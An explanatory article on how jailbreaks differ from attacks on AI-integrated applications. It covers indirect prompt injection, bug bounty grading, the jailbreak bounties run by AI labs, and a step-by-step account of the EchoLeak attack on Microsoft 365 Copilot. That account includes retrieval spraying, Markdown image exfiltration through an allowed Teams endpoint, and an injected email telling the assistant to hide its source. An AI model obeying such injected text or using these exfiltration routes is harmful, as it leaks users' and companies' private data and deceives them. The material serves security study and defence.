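# Exploiting AI-integrated applications compared with jailbreaking models: security research and bug bounties

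## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and bug bounties: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by repeatedly computing a likely next token (a word or a piece of one). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since 2023, companies have also been connecting the models to mailboxes, documents, web browsers and databases to make AI-integrated applications. When the model can take actions through tools, often several in a row without asking, people call the application an agent.

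An attacker can target the model or the application around it. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its maker meant it to refuse. An exploit of an AI-integrated application makes the surrounding system leak data, change records or run code for the attacker. People often confuse the two, partly because both can begin with a few clever sentences in plain English. Several AI companies pay outsiders to find both kinds of flaw, often through bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for security reports that meet published rules.

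### One email assistant, three attacks

Suppose a company sells an email assistant. It rents the model from an AI lab, writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before everything else) and gives the model tools to search and read a customer's mail and to send replies. A server holds all customers' mail.

One customer wants a recipe for napalm. The model refuses, so she wraps the request in a piece of fiction and keeps adjusting the story until the recipe comes out. That is a jailbreak. She is the attacker, and nobody's mail has gone anywhere. Any harm falls outside the product, on the people she might use the recipe against, or on the reputations of the company and the lab if she posts a screenshot. The component that failed is the model's training to refuse, and only the lab can redo that. (The company can put a filter in front of the model, which helps a bit.)

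Another customer receives an email from a stranger containing a request, perhaps in white text on a white background, to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. When she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail, it reads the stranger's message and forwards the figures. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page, file or tool result that the model reads while serving someone else. It is also zero-click, since the victim only used the product normally. The attacker never had an account. The model followed instructions in a stranger's text, and the application let it send mail to any address straight after reading them. The lab can make the first failure rarer, while the company can rule out the second by restricting where the assistant may send things.

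In the last attack, a man with an ordinary account notices that the app's requests to the server include an account number. He changes the number, and the server returns someone else's mailbox because it doesn't check that the account belongs to him. He can read any user's mail this way. The attack needs no clever wording and doesn't involve the model, and the same bug could occur in a web shop. The company can fix it completely on its own, probably in an afternoon.

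The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, tried to separate the two terms. On his definition, prompt injection requires an application to concatenate text its developer trusts with untrusted text and feed both to the model. Jailbreaking is an attack on the safety training and filters of the model itself. Willison worried that a company that buys a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks may block requests for napalm but let the forwarding request through. That request contains nothing objectionable and is an attack only because someone other than the customer wrote it.

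The terms overlap. Willison concedes that a user can sometimes jailbreak a product by overriding its system prompt, because some products keep part of their safety rules there. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. That grouping is defensible as taxonomy, but it obscures who each attack harms.

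In 2024 Willison thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was embarrassment, but that view is now out of date. In June 2026 the US government responded to a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with an export control directive barring foreign nationals from that model and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers (Willison, 2026). The reported method amounted to asking the model to fix flawed code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended, so the parties disagreed about whether a jailbreak had taken place.

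The line between injection and a missing permission check is also blurred. Hackers asked Meta's AI support bot to link prominent Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and it did. Willison (2026) found this hard to believe until several sources had confirmed it. The whole attack took place in a chat window, but the wording hardly mattered, because Meta had let the bot complete an account recovery without properly checking who was asking. That makes the case much closer to the example of the man with the account number than to that of the stranger's email.

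### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The term "prompt injection" predates the serious form of the problem. On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on the model GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, and called it a prompt-injection attack. Willison, who gave it the same name four months later, credits that tweet. At that time the attacker was the user. In this form, called direct prompt injection, instructions typed by the user override those of the application's developer. The standard example is a user getting a translation service to write pirate verse, which does little harm.

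Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone other than the user. Applications had begun to fetch web pages and documents and place them in the prompt, and the team argued that fetching untrusted text for a model is like running untrusted code on a computer. They built a mock assistant with tools for web search, email, an address book and long-term notes, then planted instructions in what it read. One email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, as a computer worm would. The assistant saved another injection in its notes and followed it again in a new session, once the user asked about the previous conversation.

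They also tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by placing text in an invisible comment on a web page open beside it. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it did not block comparable text on the page.

These were demonstrations, and the team did not measure success rates. It wrote the mock assistant's emails and web pages itself, and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a similar real product. Injections aimed at the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs. However, the attack texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The team reported its findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but acknowledged that whether they counted as an undiscovered vulnerability was a "grey area", because it was already well known that prompts could steer models.

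Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals against expecting a similar fix. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the stranger's email as a single stream of tokens and has one operation, predicting the next token. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text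 all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying mechanism lacks. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

Current models receive tags marking each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they are trained to rank those sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the tags work. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from a model's internal activity. When they applied the probes to passages that read like a user's request but were tagged as a tool result, the passages registered mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success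 rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In another set of tests, the team reworded the injected text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. These results help explain the NCSC's point, because they show that an attacker can outweigh the tags by writing in the right style.

Defenders have made real progress in reducing how often attacks succeed in practice. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it; Willison reported in June 2026 that 6,000 attempts had failed. In August Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models. The models were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode where a separate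 model reviews each action first. This level of resistance may well be enough against a casual attacker.

A determined attack is harder to rule out. Willison (2025), in his running series *Prompt injection*, describes an October 2025 study in which fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human contestants in a prize competition beat all of them. The 2026 models are better than what those researchers faced. But a long run of failed attacks is evidence about the attacks people tried. It doesn't give a reason why an attack cannot work, as a parameterised query does for SQL injection.

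### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

If nobody can be sure that a model will ignore instructions from strangers, the possible damage depends largely on what the model can access and do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The imagined email assistant has all three by design. Its customers want it to read their mail, some of that mail comes from strangers, and it can send email.

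The way out is the part developers underestimate. An agent needs no "send" button to carry out exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read. Any web request will do, even one that loads a picture, because the address of the picture can contain the stolen text. The email product Superhuman had this problem in January 2026. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and an injected message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form, by way of an image address on a Google domain from which the product allowed images to load. (EchoLeak, an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, followed the same pattern.)

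Willison found that vendors fix most such reported flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI now offers this as a setting called Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits outbound network requests but doesn't try to keep injected text away from the model. Fixed rules in ordinary software enforce the limits, so that layer has no model for an attacker to persuade. Willison liked the feature, but inferred from it that ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode lacks robust protection against a determined data thief.

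An injected email could also do harm without sending any data out, for example by telling the assistant to delete the customer's mail. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, therefore covers the power to change things as well as to communicate outwards. Until someone can reliably detect injections, it says, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to change things or communicate outwards. Willison praised the rule but pointed out that untrusted input plus the power to change things can do harm on its own, and Meta relabelled the two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". Under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties should have a human approving its actions or some other reliable check. An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that human approval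 is a weak safeguard. Testers put one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid participants refused it.

Security engineers encountered the underlying fault long before language models existed. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing file was in the compiler's directory, and one user gave the name of that file. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

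According to Hardy, the compiler got its authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who passes tokens instead of file names can only pass files he already has rights to.

Like the compiler, the email assistant is a confused deputy, because it uses the customer's authority to follow the stranger's instructions. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning that the compiler could be fixed but the model may not be fixable, because the customer's instructions and the stranger's text reach it through the same channel. The remaining option is to reduce the model's authority. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model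 processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do, which is very little. This is safe, but it rules out tasks people buy such assistants for, such as "Find the flight number in that email and forward it to my partner", which combines an outsider's text with the customer's privileges in a single step.

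### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher finds the missing permission check. She first reads the company's published rules. These define the scope, which is the products and kinds of flaw for which the programme accepts reports or pays, and how she may test, usually on accounts she owns. Her report describes the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and what an attacker could gain.

The next step is triage, in which an employee, or someone at a bounty platform working for the company, repeats the steps in the report, checks it against the scope and looks for earlier reports of the same flaw. Duplicates normally earn nothing, including flaws the company says it had already found itself, a claim outsiders can't easily check. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a web page could lead Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links Claude followed. Anthropic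 fixed the flaw but paid no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified it.

If the triager accepts the report, they assign it a severity, a grade of how much harm the flaw allows. A table in the rules sets the payment for each grade, with more for a critical flaw than for a high one. Some programmes pay when they accept the report, and others pay after the flaw is fixed. The engineers write the fix, and the researcher can usually publish once it is released.

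Many programmes grade flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now at version 4.0, which is maintained by a non-profit called FIRST. It scores a flaw from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical. Part of the score reflects how easy the attack is, including whether it works over the internet, what access it requires and whether a victim has to do anything. The rest reflects the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system still works). The missing permission check rates as severe on nearly every measure, because the attack works remotely from any account, requires no action by the victim and makes all the mail readable.

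Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that numbers known security flaws so that vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711 (Willison, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*). The number does not indicate how severe a flaw is. Flaws in hosted services have often gone without a number because customers have no fix to install.

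All of this suits ordinary software, and it can also be applied to some prompt injection. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), written for the bounty platform Intigriti, describes an injection that makes a customer-service chatbot look up another customer's order. This breaches confidentiality, so CVSS applies. Triage is harder because a model can respond differently each time, so a triager may follow the steps exactly and still not reproduce the attack. A useful report therefore states a success rate, the share of attempts in which the same attack works.

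Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents, which could then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days before he published, and Willison wrote that no mitigation yet covered the full class of attack.

Jailbreaks fit the system worst. Barlow points out that a model that produces hateful language on demand hasn't leaked or altered anything, and that the harm depends on where the words appear, such as in marketing for a children's book or on an internal page. She wants each company to grade such reports by its own worst outcomes, and to reward severity, repeatability and real exposure more than cleverness. Intigriti sells help with drawing up such grading tables, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the gap it describes is real, because a CVSS calculator gives the napalm recipe 0.0 when there is no loss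 of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

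## Prizes for jailbreaks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Gray Swan

A jailbreak may score zero under CVSS, but Anthropic and OpenAI each offer tens of thousands of dollars for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's refusals across many forbidden questions. Both companies are most interested in those that would help someone make a biological weapon.

Public contests began with milder material. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 people red-teamed models from eight companies, attacking them with permission to find weaknesses. They scored points mostly for getting a model to write something it shouldn't, such as a political falsehood or a discriminatory remark, and few of these texts could have hurt anyone outside the contest.

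### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in some domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. The definition is based on a novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The novice can't check whether an answer is right, so the method has to work reliably. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the method has to work on nearly every question the novice would ask, not just one. The answers have to be detailed because general knowledge isn't enough to carry out the steps.

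The team's defence uses two extra models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to check what the user types and what the main model writes. Their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics that allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses this list to generate both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The team translates and rephrases these, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results along with a set of harmless questions.

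The output classifier runs while the main model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Training adds up the error after every token, so the classifier learns to react early.

Anthropic invited 405 people through the bounty platform HackerOne to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of them took an active part over two months. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for one method that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attempts took about 4,700 hours, or at least 3,200 on a cautious reading of the usage logs.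 No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the team required a similar level of detail, the best attacker got answers to six.

The report that came closest to winning in two months of jailbreaking exposed an ordinary software bug. It looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the team found that the output classifier had worked. A programming error in the software around it let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer.

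The prototype refused too many harmless questions, which made jailbreaks easier to block, and it cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that the company had generated automatically. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Because the set of prompts was fixed, the test didn't measure how well the classifiers would block people, who can change their approach after a failed attempt.

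In February 2025 Anthropic put a model protected by safeguards online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline because its method had to be reworked for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

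The demo was in some ways easier to beat than a real product. Entrants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real poisoner could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. (The grader was itself a copy of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions.) Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could retrain them and investigate accounts that kept triggering them. Still, a comparable number of hours had produced no win in the invited test. The two systems weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few thousand hours without a win is weak evidence that a system is secure.

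### What the two companies pay now

Anthropic set its top payment at $15,000 in the summer of 2024. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 in an invitation-only round on classifiers it had not yet released, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs continuously and currently pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats.

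Researchers apply to join Anthropic's program and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They get free access to a copy of the most advanced model with its live classifiers, and a set of biological questions they may not share. Anthropic pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate, using an internal rubric and its sole discretion. Researchers can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, which is a tighter rule than they usually accept for ordinary software. Anyone who finds an SQL injection on Anthropic's systems has to report it under a separate policy.

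OpenAI now offers more. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people experienced in AI red-teaming, security or chemical and biological risk to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act through tools. They had to find one prompt that would get it to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the same challenge for the company's next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to clear all ten questions with a single prompt, from a fresh chat and without setting off moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

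In April 2026, OpenAI cut the list to five biology questions for GPT-5.5 and accepted attacks only through its programming app, Codex Desktop (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Three months later it turned these rounds into a standing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. The programme covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Applicants need a ChatGPT account and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI tells accepted researchers about later changes in scope, so outsiders can't easily confirm that the prize now covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

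OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any of these rounds. It may have doubled the prize to attract better attackers after nobody had won, or because the reports it received were worth more than it had been paying. Anthropic's accounts of its 2025 tests are much more useful to an outsider because they include figures for the people, hours and money involved.

### Gray Swan's contests and attacks on agents

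Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, opened its public Arena in September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that the first targets were chatbots. Some were jailbroken within minutes, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

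By 2025 Gray Swan's contestants were attacking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with 22 agents in 44 simulated deployments. Contestants won by getting an agent to break one of its policies, for example by accessing data without authorization or making an illicit payment. Some attacks came through the chat and others through text planted in material the agent read. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Even that rate, about one in thirty, is useful to an attacker, who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. When the team ran a selection of the strongest attacks against 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

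Models have become much more robust since then, and Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with harder tasks. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes in the Arena's largest contest so far, which added new scenarios each week until 2 November. Contestants had to hijack agents by indirect prompt injection, through material such as web pages and forum posts. Fredrikson told Kahn that setting up such attacks takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000 people, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to retain members.

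A win is judged differently when the target can act. Someone grading answers about biology has to decide how much detail is too much, and Anthropic's demo handled this by comparing each answer with one from an unguarded model. Actions leave a clearer record. For example, a judge can check whether the agent called the payment tool with the attacker's account number, and a promise to pay shouldn't count. The judge also has to determine whose instruction the agent was following, since paying a bill is normal when the user asked for it. Even then, a win in a simulated workplace shows only that the model attempted the action. A real company might have blocked the payment with a fixed list of approved recipients.

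OpenAI's biology bounties avoid these questions. ChatGPT agent and Codex can both take actions, but a contestant won by getting answers out of them.

### Why a jailbreak can be a serious security failure

Whether a jailbreak's output is worth $50,000 depends on what information and help the model can provide. A jailbreak hardly matters if the model offers only what a search engine would find. If the model can help with a weapon or an intrusion better than anything else available, its safeguards are the main thing keeping that help from anyone with an account, and a universal jailbreak removes them for a whole subject at once. The safeguards then act as a permission check, although their failure harms strangers rather than customers.

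Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use, and when its classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without some of those safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it to selected partners, initially cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Someone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's hacking safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

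Anthropic also widened its blocks from a narrow set of questions about biological weapons to most of biology. One reason was a test in which models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. These models did better than sophisticated ones built specifically for proteins, and Anthropic feared that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

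In *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. The GPT-6.2 models that followed in November are also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

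These are the companies' own ratings, and a frightening model can be good publicity. But OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The delay was probably expensive, which suggests that the rating was not just for publicity.

The argument covers only jailbreaks that unlock something new, and the one that took Fable 5 offline in June probably didn't. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came from researchers at Amazon, who got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though the government lifted its export controls on 30 June.

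After this episode Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Graders score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

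The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This scale suits jailbreaks better than CVSS does because it measures what the attacker gains, but a grade can therefore go out of date as soon as a competitor releases a stronger model.

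The maker still largely decides what counts as a jailbreak. When someone publicly claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the others contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but it was reviewing a claim about its own model and had an incentive to play it down. 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI with its own jailbreak score, has the opposite incentive. Its *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* argues that the number of working bypasses matters more than the one that makes the news, though eleven jailbreaks that unlock nothing new would still pose little danger.

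### Limits of paying for jailbreaks

Even where the argument holds, the bounties cover only part of the danger. The top prizes Anthropic and OpenAI advertise are for biology, although the most severe rating OpenAI gives its newest models is for hacking. Anthropic ran a bounty on Fable 5's hacking safeguards before launch. When it restored the model, it opened a HackerOne programme for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks but announced no reward. OpenAI and Google exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties.

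Private programmes also limit who gets to attack. The bounty before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, yet the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one within a brief testing window. Salaried specialists may be better attackers than outsiders who are paid only if they succeed. Anthropic has used both. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for supporting the human red-teaming of the successor system, and British and American government institutes for attacking versions of it. Secrecy has a good justification, since publishing a working universal jailbreak for biology is dangerous, but it may keep other companies from hearing about a method that could also work on their models.

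Paying for jailbreak reports doesn't produce a lasting fix either, whereas a programmer only has to add a missing permission check once. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

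OpenAI relies on several layers of defence for the same reason. In its tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later detection have to deal with the rest. A bounty on defences like these supplies new attacks to train against and a rough idea of what a successful attack costs, both of which the company needs again for the next model.

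Bounty hunters attacking a finished product sometimes cannot detect that one layer of its safeguards has failed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier models had refused more often under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests all along.

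## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft had also protected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office programs, with several layers of defence. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the startup Aim Security, reported a flaw it named EchoLeak. A single email could get past all of the defences and make Copilot send a company's private data to an outsider. The attacker needed no account at the company, and the employee who received the email didn't have to open it.

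### How Copilot finds mail and documents

A language model has no access to a company's sales figures unless something adds them to its input. Copilot retrieves such information each time an employee asks a question, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot searches for material relevant to the question, adds what it finds to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model. It then checks the model's response before showing it to the employee.

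The search covers sources including the employee's mail and files, and works partly by matching words. It also uses a semantic index, which turns each piece of text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an employee looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The index can find it even if the colleague wrote "excited" or "amazed". Administrators can exclude some sites from the index, but they can't switch it off.

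Copilot retrieves only what the employee already has permission to see, which rules out the attack by the man with the account number. But these permissions don't depend on who wrote the text. An employee may read everything in her inbox, including mail from strangers. Someone outside the company can't use Copilot, but if he knows her address, he can send her an email that may end up in the prompt beside the company's confidential files.

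### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, follows the email through each control. The first was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions and keep them from the main model. Aim worded its email as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI or an assistant, and the classifier let it through. This was a failure on the model side, and it was hard to avoid because ordinary office mail is full of similar instructions, such as an auditor's request for documents.

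Copilot then had to retrieve the email, and the attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. An email about one subject occupies one point in the index, so Copilot will retrieve it only for questions close to that point. Aim therefore wrote a very long email with sections presented as guides to common office matters, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated its instructions in each one. Retrieval systems usually split long texts into chunks and index each chunk separately, which let one email cover many subjects. Ravia calls this RAG spraying.

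Aim had considered a subtler method, using small misspellings to change a text's position in the index while leaving it readable to the model. In a trial with one of OpenAI's embedding models, which produce such vectors, the similarity between a text and its misspelled copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" were more similar to each other than that. But Aim didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it relied on the headings, and Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

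No control malfunctioned at the retrieval step. The application simply had none that kept outside mail away from questions about internal business.

With the email and the private data in the same prompt, the model failed to separate instructions from data and followed the email's instructions. It wrote the most sensitive item it could find into a web address. It could take only what was already in its context, which consisted of the conversation so far, the retrieved material and some preloaded details such as names, so what the attacker got depended on what the employee had been asking about.

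Copilot couldn't send email, so an attacker needed another way to get the data out. Models format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses plain characters to mark headings, links and pictures, which the chat page then displays. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites before the employee could click them. But Markdown also lets a writer put a link's address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and the redaction code missed that form. On its own, this ordinary software bug allowed an attack that required the employee to click a link.

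Browsers normally load images automatically, so an image would remove the need for the click. Aim had the model write an image in the labelled form, which also escaped redaction, but the browser didn't load it. The Copilot page's Content Security Policy (CSP) listed the domains from which the browser could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list.

The list included many of Microsoft's own domains, so Aim looked for a service on one of them that would fetch any address it received. A SharePoint service did, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then found one in Teams that required no invitation. The browser requested the picture from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text. Web engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw unrelated to language models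 that lets an outsider choose which addresses a company's server contacts.

Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led the employee to the email. In the email, Aim asked the "recipient" never to refer to the message, for compliance reasons, and the model did not mention it.

### Timeline, fix and score

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Aim spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw. He said it took that long partly because Aim had to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a kind of attack they hadn't dealt with before.

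Goldman describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background and acting on the message when it reads it, but Ravia says an employee first has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. EchoLeak still counts as zero-click because asking Copilot questions is normal use, though an attacker might have had to wait for the right question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), mentions two changes. Copilot began stripping pictures and labelled links from outside emails, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

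Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the stolen data would have left through Microsoft's own servers.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating, according to the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The attack worked over the internet without an account or any action by the victim, and it exposed highly confidential data. NIST, the US standards agency, scored it 7.5. Unlike Microsoft, NIST judged that the attack did not reach beyond the component containing the flaw and did no damage to integrity.

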